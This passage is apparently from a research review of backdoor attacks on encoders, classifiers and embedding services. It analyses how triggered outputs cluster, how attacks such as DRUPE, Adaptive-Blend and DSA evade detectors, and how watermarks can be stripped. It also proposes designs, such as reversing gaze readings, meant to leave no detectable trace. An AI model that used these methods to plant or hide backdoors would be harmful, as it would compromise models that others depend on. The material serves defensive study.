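In most of these tests, the user trains only a small classifier on top of the encoder. Tao and colleagues also tried training the whole model, including the encoder, on the user's data. DRUPE's success rate then fell from 96.72% to 48.55%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 74.43% to 76.18%.

This test doesn't show that a hidden backdoor is easier to remove than an obvious one, because Tao and colleagues report it only for DRUPE, with no figure for BadEncoder. The drop may have nothing to do with the hiding. They attribute it to the retraining, which they compare to training a new model from scratch. A success rate of 48.55% on ten categories is still far above chance. Lighter treatment was less effective, with the attack still succeeding 81% of the time after fine-tuning and 85% after fine-pruning on a different task. People who use CLIP without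 further training don't get this protection.

### How unlikely is a revealing set of images?

The average similarity doesn't show how the triggered embeddings are arranged. Three equal, perfectly tight groups at right angles to one another would have an average pairwise similarity of 1/3, because a third of all pairs would have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0. With its usual three references, DRUPE had an average pairwise similarity of 0.34 on one of the encoders. With two references it was 0.49, close to the 1/2 that two such groups would give. But with five or ten references it stayed at 0.35 instead of falling to 1/5 or 1/10, so the matches at two and three references may be a coincidence.

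Tao and colleagues accept that triggered images drawn to the same reference may resemble one another. If a defender happened to pick clean images that would all go to the same reference once the trigger was added, DECREE could find the trigger. They argue that this is extremely unlikely. Suppose there are k references with equal shares of the images, and DECREE needs m images. The first image can go to any reference, and each of the others has to match it, so the probability is about

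(1/k)^(m−1)

They take k = 3 and m = 15, which gives (1/3)^14, or about 2 in 10 million.

This calculation requires all 15 images to share a reference, but another of their experiments suggests that fewer are enough. They gave DECREE sets in which a known share of the images went to one reference and the rest were random. When that share was 80%, DECREE found nine of ten backdoored encoders and flagged no clean ones, for an accuracy of 95%. It found two at 60% and none at 40%.

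Of 15 images, 80% is 12. Under the same assumptions, the probability that at least 12 share a reference is

3 · Σ C(15, j) (1/3)^j (2/3)^(15−j), for j = 12 to 15

where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 15 images. This comes to about 0.00086, or roughly 9 in 10,000. It's about 4,000 times the original estimate.

One random set would still almost certainly reveal nothing, but a defender can draw as many sets as they like. After about 810 draws, the chance of having drawn at least one revealing set is 50%. At the 15 to 20 seconds per search that DECREE took in earlier tests, this would take around four hours. Weaker sets, in which 9 to 11 of the 15 images share a reference, might also help. They make up about 9% of draws. If DECREE succeeded on a fifth of them, as it did on two of ten encoders at 60%, the overall chance of detection would be nearly 2% per draw.

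The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If one reference attracted 60% of the images instead of an equal share, at least 12 of 15 would go to it in about 9% of draws. If the shares were equal but DECREE needed 50 images, with 40 sharing a reference, the probability would be only about 5 in 100 billion. The figure of 15 comes from Tao and colleagues' experience, and we don't know whether the 80% result would hold for sets that small.

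False alarms are a more serious obstacle. In its original tests, DECREE wrongly flagged two of 111 clean encoders after one search each. At that rate, running hundreds of searches on a clean encoder would almost always flag it. Small sets also make it easier to find a misleading patch. A defender would need a much stricter limit on trigger size, perhaps set by running the same number of searches on a trusted encoder.

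Defenders may also be able to do better by grouping similar images than by choosing images at random. DRUPE pulls each triggered image to the nearest reference, so similar images may tend to go to the same one. Tao and colleagues tried sorting clean images into three groups by their embeddings and running DECREE on each group, but the accuracy was only 60%.

The figure of 2 in 10 million is therefore not good evidence that the backdoor is safe from a defender who searches repeatedly, although repeated searches may still fail to expose DRUPE in practice. The direct test, in which DECREE detected none of ten encoders, is better evidence, but it covers only a defender who searches once.

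### Federated learning

In 2025, researchers applied the same distance to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The attacker is one of the participants and controls only their own training.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, used sliced Wasserstein distance to bring the features of triggered images closer to those of the target category, instead of training the model directly to give those images the target label. They write that this makes the attacker's updates less conspicuous but weakens the backdoor, especially with a fixed trigger, so they also optimise the trigger. Against six defences on three datasets, the attack succeeded 98.3% to 100% of the time, whereas two of the defences reduced a basic attack's success rate to below 1% on every dataset.

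It's hard to tell how much of this success comes from the distance, because a rival attack that optimises its trigger without matching distributions also had success rates of at least 94% against five of the six defences. The two attacks differed most clearly against the sixth, which looks for signs that triggered inputs lie outside the normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the rival's success rate to 54%, but SPA's was still 98%.

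As Zhu and colleagues write it, SPA's alignment term averages the distances between each triggered image and each target image, rather than comparing the two distributions as a whole. The best position for one triggered image therefore doesn't depend on where the others are, so the term doesn't push them apart. If the code follows the formula, SPA could still produce a tight cluster in the middle of the target category.

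*IPBA* applies the Wasserstein distance to encoders that several participants train together. Its objective closely resembles that of *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also uses a Wasserstein distance to help keep the trigger inconspicuous. Encoder training teaches a model to ignore small changes of colour and lighting, so the model may also learn to ignore a faint trigger. Both attacks try to prevent this. IPBA trains its trigger to differ from those changes, and its success rate fell from 99.94% to 42.32% without this step.

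IPBA succeeded on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered images across nine combinations of encoder and task. The triggered embeddings mixed with the clean ones in a two-dimensional plot, but such a plot can hide differences in other dimensions, and the paper gives no pairwise similarities. IPBA's formula compares each triggered image with its own clean version, so it also has no term for spreading the triggered embeddings apart. When the researchers removed the distance term, the main change they reported was that the trigger became easy to see.

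DECREE missed IPBA on all six encoder and task combinations tested. The triggers it found had relative sizes of 0.19 to 0.37, well above its limit of 0.1. However, DECREE looks for a small patch, and IPBA makes faint changes throughout the image. DECREE had already missed CTRL, an older attack whose trigger covers the whole image, so IPBA might have escaped detection even with tightly clustered embeddings.

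## Can an attacker who controls only some data weaken the cluster?

DRUPE and similar attacks hide the cluster by adding terms to the training objective. An attacker who controls only some of the data can't change the objective and can only choose the samples and labels they contribute.

### Correctly labelled samples with the trigger

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, looked for a way to weaken the cluster in image classifiers by controlling only some of the data. They began with two possible reasons why a classifier's hidden features separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The network may learn a very strong signal for the trigger, since it has to outweigh everything else in the picture. The network may also learn a shortcut, "trigger means target", that ignores the rest of the picture.

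In an ordinary attack, every sample with the trigger has the target label, so the shortcut fits the data perfectly. Qi and colleagues add other samples that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. The shortcut gives wrong answers on these, so the network has to use both the trigger and the picture's content to fit all the samples. The features of the poisoned samples should then retain more of that content and look more like those of clean samples.

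The added samples also weaken the attack. If half of the triggered samples have the target label and half have their correct labels, the trigger by itself makes the target label only 50% likely. When Qi and colleagues used this even split, with the same trigger in training and in the attack, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. We would expect a large drop, but the close match to 50% is partly luck, because a classifier returns its top label rather than choosing labels in proportion to their probabilities.

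To recover some of the backdoor's lost strength, attackers put weakened versions of the trigger in the training data and use the full trigger at test time. The network has seen correct labels only with weak triggers, so the full trigger can still outweigh the image's content in determining the output. The weak versions also vary from sample to sample, which is meant to keep the features of poisoned samples from clustering.

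### Four detectors on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint image over the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches. In each test, 150 poisoned images had the wrong label.

The table compares each attack with a version that has no correctly labelled triggered samples. The last four columns give the share of mislabelled samples that each detector removed: activation clustering, the spectral test, and two newer detectors, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn tests whether two groups fit a class's features better than one. SPECTRE improves the spectral test with statistics that a few poisoned samples can't easily distort.

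| Attack | Success rate | Spectral test | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary patches | 100% | 62.7% | 0% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 98.8% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Activation clustering missed the ordinary attacks too, so its zeros are weak evidence about the new ones. The poisoned samples made up only about 3% of their class, and k-means had already performed poorly at such a low share on handwritten digits. SPECTRE's results are the most informative of the four defenses. After SPECTRE cleaned the data and Qi and colleagues retrained the network, the ordinary blend attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and Adaptive-Blend 69%.

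Qi and colleagues also measured the separation directly with the silhouette score, using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned. If a is a sample's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The averages were 0.26 to 0.47 for six ordinary attacks, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

The average score can be low even when the poisoned features form a tight cluster, because clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by more than 30 to 1. If all the poisoned features were at the exact center of the clean ones, each poisoned sample would score 1. Each clean sample would score about −0.29, because in a space with many dimensions, two random clean points are about √2 times as far from each other as from their center. The average over the class would then be about −0.25. The low scores therefore show that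 the poisoned features weren't far from the clean ones, but they don't show how close the poisoned features were to one another.

In two-dimensional plots, the poisoned samples looked mixed with the clean ones. But Qi and colleagues still found some difference when they fitted the best flat boundary between the two groups, and they write that data poisoning alone has not yet made the groups indistinguishable.

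### What the lower separation cost

The trade-off is clearest in a test that varied the number of correctly labelled samples in Adaptive-Blend and kept the 150 mislabelled ones.

| Correctly labelled samples with the trigger | Success rate | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
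| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

(The attack can't really have become stronger after the defence, as it seems to have done with 200 samples. Each figure is an average of three runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.)

Even without correctly labelled samples, weakening and varying the triggers made the poisoned samples harder to detect. SPECTRE removed 67% of them, compared with 96% for the ordinary blend attack, and the attack succeeded just as often. Adding correctly labelled samples reduced the share removed to 7% but lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Without the varied triggers, adding those samples had lowered the success rate from 89% to 52%, so the triggers recovered about two thirds of that loss.

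The correctly labelled samples in Adaptive-Blend must hide the features in some way beyond weakening the attack, because a weaker attack can still be easy to detect. An ordinary blend attack with only 50 poisoned images succeeded 69.7% of the time, less often than Adaptive-Blend, yet SPECTRE removed 84% of its samples.

On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch's success rate was only 1.2 points below that of the ordinary patches. It did worse on a different network, VGG-16, where it succeeded 63.6% of the time and the spectral test removed 53% of its samples. On traffic signs, it succeeded 63.1% of the time and the spectral test removed 74% of its samples. An ordinary patch attack on the signs succeeded 99.5% of the time, but it used a different patch, which may explain part of the gap.

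The method also works only if the attacker uses neither too few samples nor too many. With 50 mislabelled images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary attack. With 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal from so many samples with the trigger, despite the correct labels.

### From hidden features to final outputs

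These results all concern the hidden features of classifiers, not their final outputs. A regression model has no arg max, so the correctly labelled samples should affect its outputs directly.

Suppose a share η of the triggered samples keep their correct answer y, the rest have the target y_T, and the model can't tell from a picture which kind it is. If training minimises the squared error, the best output is

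(1 − η) y_T + η y

With an even split and a target of 0°, a person looking 20° to the right would get a reading of 10°. The triggered readings would have half the spread of clean ones and a quarter of their variance, but they would miss the target by half its distance from the correct answer. A stronger trigger in the attack might bring the readings closer to the target, but they would then cluster more tightly again. This suggests that Qi and colleagues' method would hide much less in a gaze estimator, though this is a prediction because they tested only classifiers.

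Their results probably carry over better to encoders, because the attacker only needs an embedding to fall somewhere in the target category's region. But many encoders learn from images without labels, so the attacker has no labels to change or keep.

### Triggered embeddings among the target class

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, by Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), describes CTRL, an attack that exploits the way encoder training pulls together two altered copies of each picture. The attacker adds a faint trigger to some pictures of the target class, such as trucks. The trigger is designed to survive the alterations, so both copies contain the trigger and parts of a truck. The poisoned data does not specify a target vector.

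Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered picture is a mixture, (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r), where f(x) comes from the picture, f(r) from the trigger, and α is the trigger's share. Training the two copies to have similar embeddings then also rewards similarity between f(x) and f(r), so the trigger's part of the embedding moves towards the trucks. When the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog, that picture's embedding also moves towards the trucks.

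Under some assumptions about the encoder, they show that the average similarity between such a dog and a clean truck is at least

α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is a small number. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 at α = 0.5, rises to 0.55 at α = 0.8 and falls to −0.05 at α = 0.95. A falling lower limit doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, but an experiment found that it does. For each triggered image, Li and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest clean neighbours belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The success rate rose and fell in much the same way.

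In a classifier trained with labels, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% however strong the trigger was. Such a classifier learns from the labels to assign even a distant cluster to the target class. A classifier built on an encoder usually learns only from clean images, so it may give a distant cluster a different label. CTRL therefore needs its cluster to be close to the target class to succeed as well as to stay hidden.

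However, the experiment counted only clean neighbours, so the share would also be 100% if all the triggered embeddings formed a tight clump among the trucks. The result shows that the triggered embeddings weren't displaced from the target class, but it doesn't measure how tightly they cluster.

The detection tests suggest that the mixing was incomplete. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, SCAn found 28% of CTRL's triggered images, compared with 63% when the same kind of trigger was in a classifier trained with labels, and 97% for a patch trigger. Activation clustering failed even when Li and colleagues gave it the labels it needs, because the target class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes.

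CTRL was also weaker than attacks on classifiers. Across three training methods, it succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100, a set with 100 categories. Li and colleagues reached 99% on CIFAR-10 only with a stronger trigger in the attack. This difference in strength could explain part of the difference in SCAn's results.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) retested CTRL in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* and got much lower success rates, 11% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and at most 4.7% on ImageNet-100. Their training blurred some of the copies, which Li and colleagues had not done. Without blurring, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 40% to 81%. An attacker who controls only the data can't choose how the copies are altered, so the backdoor's strength depends on the routine choices of whoever trains the model.

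### Making the attack stronger brings the cluster back

Chen and colleagues think that earlier poisoning attacks on encoders were weak because the picture outside the trigger still influenced the embedding. For example, the embedding of a panda picture with the trigger still partly resembles that of an ordinary panda picture. Their attack, Noisy Alignment, imitates BadEncoder, which removes most of this influence when it pulls triggered embeddings towards the embedding of a reference image.

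Noisy Alignment tries to get the same effect through the data. It creates poisoned images so that training often treats a picture of the target class and an unrelated picture containing the trigger as two copies of the same picture. To give both similar embeddings, the encoder has to ignore the unrelated content. The attack thus deliberately removes variation, which should make the triggered embeddings more concentrated.

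This made the attack considerably stronger on ImageNet-100. Noisy Alignment succeeded 65% to 97% of the time across four training methods, compared with 34% to 70% for SSLBackdoor, an older attack that only puts the trigger on pictures of the target class. BadEncoder reached 94% to 98%. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate was 73% to 86%. (Chen and colleagues report that they poisoned 0.5% of the data, but the 2,500 images they mention for CIFAR-10 would be 5%.)

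They then tried the detectors DECREE, Beatrix and DeDe. DeDe uses a decoder to check whether an embedding fits its image. The table gives the AUCs.

| Dataset and detector | BadEncoder | SSLBackdoor | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DECREE | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeDe | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-100, DECREE | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
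| ImageNet-100, DeDe | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, DECREE detected Noisy Alignment almost as well as BadEncoder, but it did no better than chance on SSLBackdoor. With the training method that Chen and colleagues use by default, Noisy Alignment succeeded 76% of the time and SSLBackdoor 68%, so Noisy Alignment was modestly more effective but much easier to detect.

DECREE's poor results on ImageNet-100 are more likely due to a weakness in the detector than to the cluster disappearing. DECREE also failed there on BadEncoder, whose outputs were tightly clustered in Tao and colleagues' tests on larger ImageNet encoders.

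### Moving away from clean data

In *DSA* (May 2026), Wang, Li and Wong propose an attack on classifiers that does roughly the opposite of distribution matching. They ask where triggered images should lie so that a classifier trained on the poisoned data gives them the target label but stays accurate on clean images.

Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered ones, and ρ the poisoned share of the data. If a clean image at x would never have the target label, a classifier that fits the poisoned data perfectly gives that label the probability

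ρ q(x) / ((1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x))

With ρ = 1% and equal densities, the probability is 1%. It reaches 50% where triggered images are 99 times as dense as clean ones. The attacker should therefore put triggered images where clean images are rare, which also leaves the classifier's outputs on most clean images unchanged.

The ratio of q to p can be large because p is small or because q is large, and a tight cluster has a large q. The analysis is therefore a reason for displacement, not for spreading the triggered images out. It also implies a limit on an attacker who controls only the data, since an ideal classifier could not learn the backdoor if triggered and clean images had exactly the same distribution. This limit applies to the images themselves, but their hidden features could still overlap.

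DSA learns a faint change for each image that moves it towards a low-density region. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, its success rate was 100% before and 79.4% after a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean images. Adaptive-Blend's success rate fell from 92.7% to 1.2% in the same test. Across four datasets and three poisoning rates, DSA's success rate after this defence was 31.5% to 100%, while the six other attacks kept at most 13.8%. Wang and colleagues think this is because clean images contain little information about the regions where DSA's triggered images lie.

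DSA may also survive fine-tuning because its objective includes a small term that rewards changes which make a clean classifier return the target label. Such changes could fool a model even after fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that triggers from another attack, BLTO, often fooled encoders that had no backdoor. DSA also survived fine-tuning much better when Wang and colleagues designed its triggers with a larger clean classifier, which fits this explanation. Testing the triggers on a model trained only on clean data would show how much of DSA's success comes from the backdoor.

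DSA avoided detection by Neural Cleanse and by STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually certain. SampDetox, a defence that perturbs samples to remove triggers, reduced DSA's success rate to 17%. But none of these methods tests for a cluster in the hidden features, and Wang and colleagues don't report how far apart the triggered and clean features are. Since DSA deliberately puts its samples where clean data are sparse, the local density methods that Huang and colleagues used on CLIP might detect them well.

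## What happens when one target is replaced by several, or by one that depends on the input?

Much of the evidence on several targets comes from embedding watermarks. Some companies sell embeddings, which are the vectors their encoder computes for texts that customers send. A dishonest customer can collect enough of these vectors to train a copy of the encoder and sell the copy's embeddings more cheaply. To be able to prove such a theft, the company plants a backdoor, called a watermark, in the embeddings it sells, and the copy learns it. The usual roles are therefore reversed, because the owner wants to hide the cluster and the thief looks for it.

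### One vector mixed into many embeddings

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced the first watermark of this kind, EmbMarker. The owner secretly picks a target vector t and a set of trigger words. If a text's original embedding is e, the customer receives

e_p = ((1 − q) e + q t) / ‖(1 − q) e + q t‖

where q is the number of trigger words in the text divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing by the length makes the result a vector of length 1 again.

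Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, texts A and B have the opposite embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and t is (0, 1).

| Trigger words in each text | Embedding of A | Embedding of B | Cosine of A with t | Cosine of A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | (−0.95, 0.32) | 0.32 | −0.8 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

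With four trigger words, both texts get exactly the target vector, as in an ideal fixed-target attack. But most texts with any trigger words have only one, so their embeddings keep most of the original meaning and form a loose group instead of a tight cluster.

To test a suspicious service, the owner sends it some texts made up entirely of trigger words and others without any, then compares the two groups' average cosine similarity to t. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. Peng and colleagues tested this on copies trained with four datasets: film reviews (SST2), emails (Enron) and two sets of news articles (MIND and AG News). The average similarity was 0.04 to 0.13 higher for the texts with trigger words, and p was below 0.00001 every time. Classifiers built on the marked embeddings were at most 0.21 percentage points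 less accurate than those built on unmarked ones. Peng and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and judged the marked ones indistinguishable from the rest.

### How a thief can find the shared vector

The marked embeddings all contain some of t, and this is enough to make t stand out. Suppose the thief has a set of embeddings that each contain one trigger word, so that q = 0.25, and that the original embeddings point evenly in all directions. Embeddings from the service in these tests have 1,536 numbers. The average squared component of a vector of length 1 along any given direction is then 1/1,536, or about 0.00065. Mixing in t shrinks this to

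0.75² × 0.00065 ≈ 0.00037

along an ordinary direction, but along t it adds 0.25² = 0.0625, which is about 170 times as much. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors is largest in this sense, so the first one would be almost exactly t.

Real embeddings are less evenly spread, because many texts share topics and style, which also produce large components. If only a tenth of the thief's embeddings were marked, t would add only 0.00625 and might not stand out among these components. The thief therefore has to pick out suspicious embeddings first.

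*WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible. Its attack looks for pairs of texts that the service rates as much more similar than an independent model does. It then computes the principal components of the suspicious embeddings and removes the first 50 from all the embeddings before training the copy. The differences in similarity that had revealed the theft fell from between 0.036 and 0.128 to between 0.003 and 0.010. The p-values rose above 0.04 on film reviews and above 0.2 on the other three datasets, well above the 0.005 threshold that Peng and colleagues require as proof. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on three datasets and rose slightly on the emails.

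A combination of the removed components could reproduce t with a cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.18 for 50 random directions. Finding that combination requires knowing t, so the thief doesn't learn t itself, but removing it is enough. The two-dimensional plots therefore didn't show a direction that was easy to find in the full space.

### Using several vectors

Shetty and colleagues designed a watermark, also called WARDEN, to resist this attack. The owner divides the trigger words into R groups and gives each group its own vector. The thief has to remove every vector to defeat the watermark.

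In the idealised calculation, using five vectors at right angles to one another, each in a fifth of the marked texts, reduces the extra component along each from 0.0625 to 0.0125. That is still about 34 times the size of an ordinary component. More vectors should therefore make the attack harder but not impossible, since the thief can remove more components. Shetty and colleagues found that removing more components sometimes worked against WARDEN, but removing many made the embeddings much less useful.

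*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the WARDEN experiments in which the removed components had a cosine similarity of 0.990 with the target when there were two vectors and 0.953 when there were five. With more vectors, verification also became stronger and accuracy fell only marginally.

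The price is a greater risk of accusing an innocent company, because each vector is another chance for a coincidence. With a threshold of p = 0.05 and independent tests, at least one of R vectors gives a false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^R

which is 5% for one vector, 23% for five and 40% for ten. At the stricter threshold of 0.005, it is about 2.5% for five. Shetty and colleagues did see unreliable p-values for unmarked models when they used many vectors. They suggest that owners test different numbers of vectors in advance and also check the difference in similarity, which stayed reliable.

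### Paraphrasing

A thief can also weaken the watermark without looking for any vector. Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024), in *WET*, had a language model reword each text several times and trained the copy on the average of the rewordings' embeddings. Some rewordings lose the trigger words, so the average contains less of the target. The table shows AUCs for telling texts with trigger words from texts without them, for EmbMarker, which has one vector, and a version of WARDEN that has four.

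| Dataset | One vector | Four vectors | One vector, paraphrased | Four vectors, paraphrased | No watermark, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 0.935 | 0.974 | 0.498 | 0.689 | 0.573 |
| SST2 | 0.950 | 0.868 | 0.682 | 0.759 | 0.708 |
| MIND | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.678 | 0.794 | 0.708 |
| AG News | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.885 |

Classifier accuracy differed by at most 0.21 points between one vector and four. After paraphrasing, the AUC for one vector was lower than for an unmarked service on three of the four datasets, so the watermark was no longer useful there. With four vectors, the AUC stayed somewhat above the unmarked value. The fourth dataset, AG News, was the exception, and its texts are several times as long as the others. Shetty and colleagues think rewording a long text is likely to add new trigger words as well as remove old ones.

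### Transforming every embedding

Their defense against paraphrasing, WET, has no trigger words or target vector. The owner multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix T and scales the result to length 1. To test a suspicious service, the owner applies the inverse of T to its embeddings and checks whether the results resemble the originals. Because every embedding is transformed the same way, there is no separate group of marked embeddings for a thief to find. Averaging doesn't help the thief either, because averaging several transformed embeddings gives the same result as transforming the average of the originals, apart from the scaling.

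WET's AUC was 1.000 on all four datasets, with and without paraphrasing, and classifiers were within 0.4 points of their accuracy with WARDEN. However, these classifiers could adapt to T because they learned from the transformed embeddings. Chen and colleagues found that the transformed embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only −0.015 to 0.010 with the originals, compared with about 0.98 for WARDEN. A customer who had stored embeddings from before the watermark couldn't compare them with new ones.

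WET also depends on the order of the numbers in each embedding. A thief can shift every number by the same number of places. This leaves the cosine similarities between embeddings unchanged, but applying the inverse of T then produces nonsense. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the shift raised the p-value above 0.7 on every dataset. EmbMarker and WARDEN can still work after such a shift if the owner uses the embedding of a real text as the target and asks the suspicious service to embed the same text. The rows of WET's matrix T are also shifted copies of one another, so a thief who recovers one row has the whole matrix.

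### Later attacks and the 2025 assessment

*Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on the added vector being independent of the text's meaning. The thief appends unrelated words to a text and measures how far its embedding moves. A marked embedding moves less because part of it stays the same, just as the embeddings of the opposite texts in the two-dimensional example were slightly closer together once each text had a trigger word. The thief then discards the texts whose embeddings barely move.

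At its best, this method identified at least 95% of the marked texts. It also works against several vectors, since each marked text still contains a constant part. EmbMarker's p-values rose to around 0.1, and WARDEN's to around 0.01. WARDEN's result would still be enough to show theft at a threshold of 0.05, but not at 0.005.

In a master's thesis, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, Shetty (2025) concludes that paraphrasing gets past the existing watermarks in most of the cases tested. Chen and colleagues got results more favourable to WARDEN, and also tested their own watermark, GeoMark. The table shows on how many of the four datasets the owner could still prove the theft at p < 0.05.

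| Watermark | After removing components | After paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini | After shifting the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The studies disagree about paraphrasing partly because they use different measures. An AUC of 0.69 means that single texts are hard to tell apart, but a difference that small can still give a very low p-value when the owner compares hundreds of texts. The disagreement over removing components is harder to explain. Fei and colleagues found that removing them defeated WARDEN on all four datasets, while Chen and colleagues found this on only one. Fei and colleagues used smaller samples of the datasets to save money, which may have made the watermark harder to verify.

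GeoMark uses a single target again but selects texts by their meaning instead of their words. It adds a fraction of the target to any embedding that falls into one of five regions, all chosen to be far from the target and from one another. The marked embeddings therefore start out very different, and the small addition doesn't bring them close together. *RegionMarker* (2025) also uses regions as triggers but gives them different targets. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt that method from its description, it produced false alarms on three of four unmarked models, though this may be due as much to their reconstruction as to the method.

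To check for any of these watermarks, the owner has to query the suspected service, and queries made up entirely of trigger words look unusual. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) describes a thief who recognises such queries and returns randomly chosen embeddings.

### Why several targets help an attacker less

A watermark has an easier job than an attack. The owner needs only a slight average pull towards the target, as small as 0.04 in cosine similarity, while an attacker usually needs each triggered output to be close to it. An attacker with k targets therefore tends to produce k tight groups. If the groups are equally large and the targets have an average cosine similarity of c with one another, the average pairwise similarity of all the triggered embeddings is

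1/k + (1 − 1/k) c

Suppose c is 0.27, the similarity of clean images in one of the encoders described earlier. The average similarity between triggered embeddings is then 1 with one target, 0.64 with two, 0.42 with five and 0.31 with twenty. The average approaches the clean value, but even with twenty targets, each triggered embedding has about a twentieth of the others as near-duplicates. Among 200 triggered embeddings, that would be nine each, which a nearest-neighbour method could detect.

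If a gaze estimator's clean yaw readings are spread between −15° and 15°, four targets at −15°, −5°, 5° and 15° could give the triggered readings about the same average and spread as the clean ones. But the triggered readings would gather at those four values, with none in between.

An attacker who uses one trigger for several targets also loses some control, because they can't be sure which target a given input will produce. Using a separate trigger for each target restores that control, but each trigger then has a fixed target of its own, as in the two-trigger gaze models that DRMGuard detected.

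### Shifting and reversing the answers

The remaining option is to make the wrong answer depend on the right one. EmbMarker partly does this. Before the scaling, it multiplies each marked embedding by 1 − q and adds the constant vector q t. In a regression model, an attacker could skip the multiplication and just add a constant to every answer. The table compares this constant shift with other backdoors for four people whose true yaw angles are −15°, −5°, 5° and 15°.

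| Effect of the trigger | Readings | Average | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15°, −5°, 5°, 15° | 0° | 11.2° | 0° |
| Fixed target of 0° | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 0° | 0° | 11.2° |
| Shift by 10° | −5°, 5°, 15°, 25° | 10° | 11.2° | 10° |
| Left and right reversed | 15°, 5°, −5°, −15° | 0° | 11.2° | 22.4° |

The shift moves the center of the readings without changing their spread. A defender who had a separate set of 1,000 triggered readings would notice this easily, because their average is accurate to about 0.35°. But if only 5% of the 1,000 readings had the trigger, the overall average would move by just 0.5°, which could easily be chance. The clearest sign might be the reading of 25°, since nobody in the clean set looked that far to the side.

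Reversing left and right leaves no such sign. The four readings are the same set of numbers as before, so their average, their spread and any distance between the two distributions are unchanged. Yet every reading is wrong, and the typical error is twice as large as with the fixed target. In general, if the readings have a variance of σ² and the trigger doesn't change their distribution, the mean squared error is

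2σ² (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the wrong answers and the right ones. Here σ² is 125. Shuffling the answers at random would give ρ = 0 and a root-mean-square error of 15.8°, while reversing them gives ρ = −1 and the largest possible error, 22.4°.

This works only if the clean readings are symmetric around 0°. If people mostly looked to the right, with readings of −5°, 5°, 15° and 25°, reversing the signs would move the average from 10° to −10°. An attacker who knew the distribution could instead swap the largest reading with the smallest, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on. This preserves any one-dimensional distribution.

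With two angles, the attacker also has to preserve the relationship between them. If people who look right also tend to look up, reversing only the yaw makes them appear to look left and up. Each angle would still have the correct distribution, but their joint distribution would be wrong. Reversing both angles solves this if the joint distribution is symmetric around its center.

A reversal is probably harder for a model to learn than a shift. A regression model's output is a weighted sum of features, so a single feature that responds to the trigger can add 10° to any reading. To reverse the readings, the trigger has to change how the model uses every feature that carries information about gaze.

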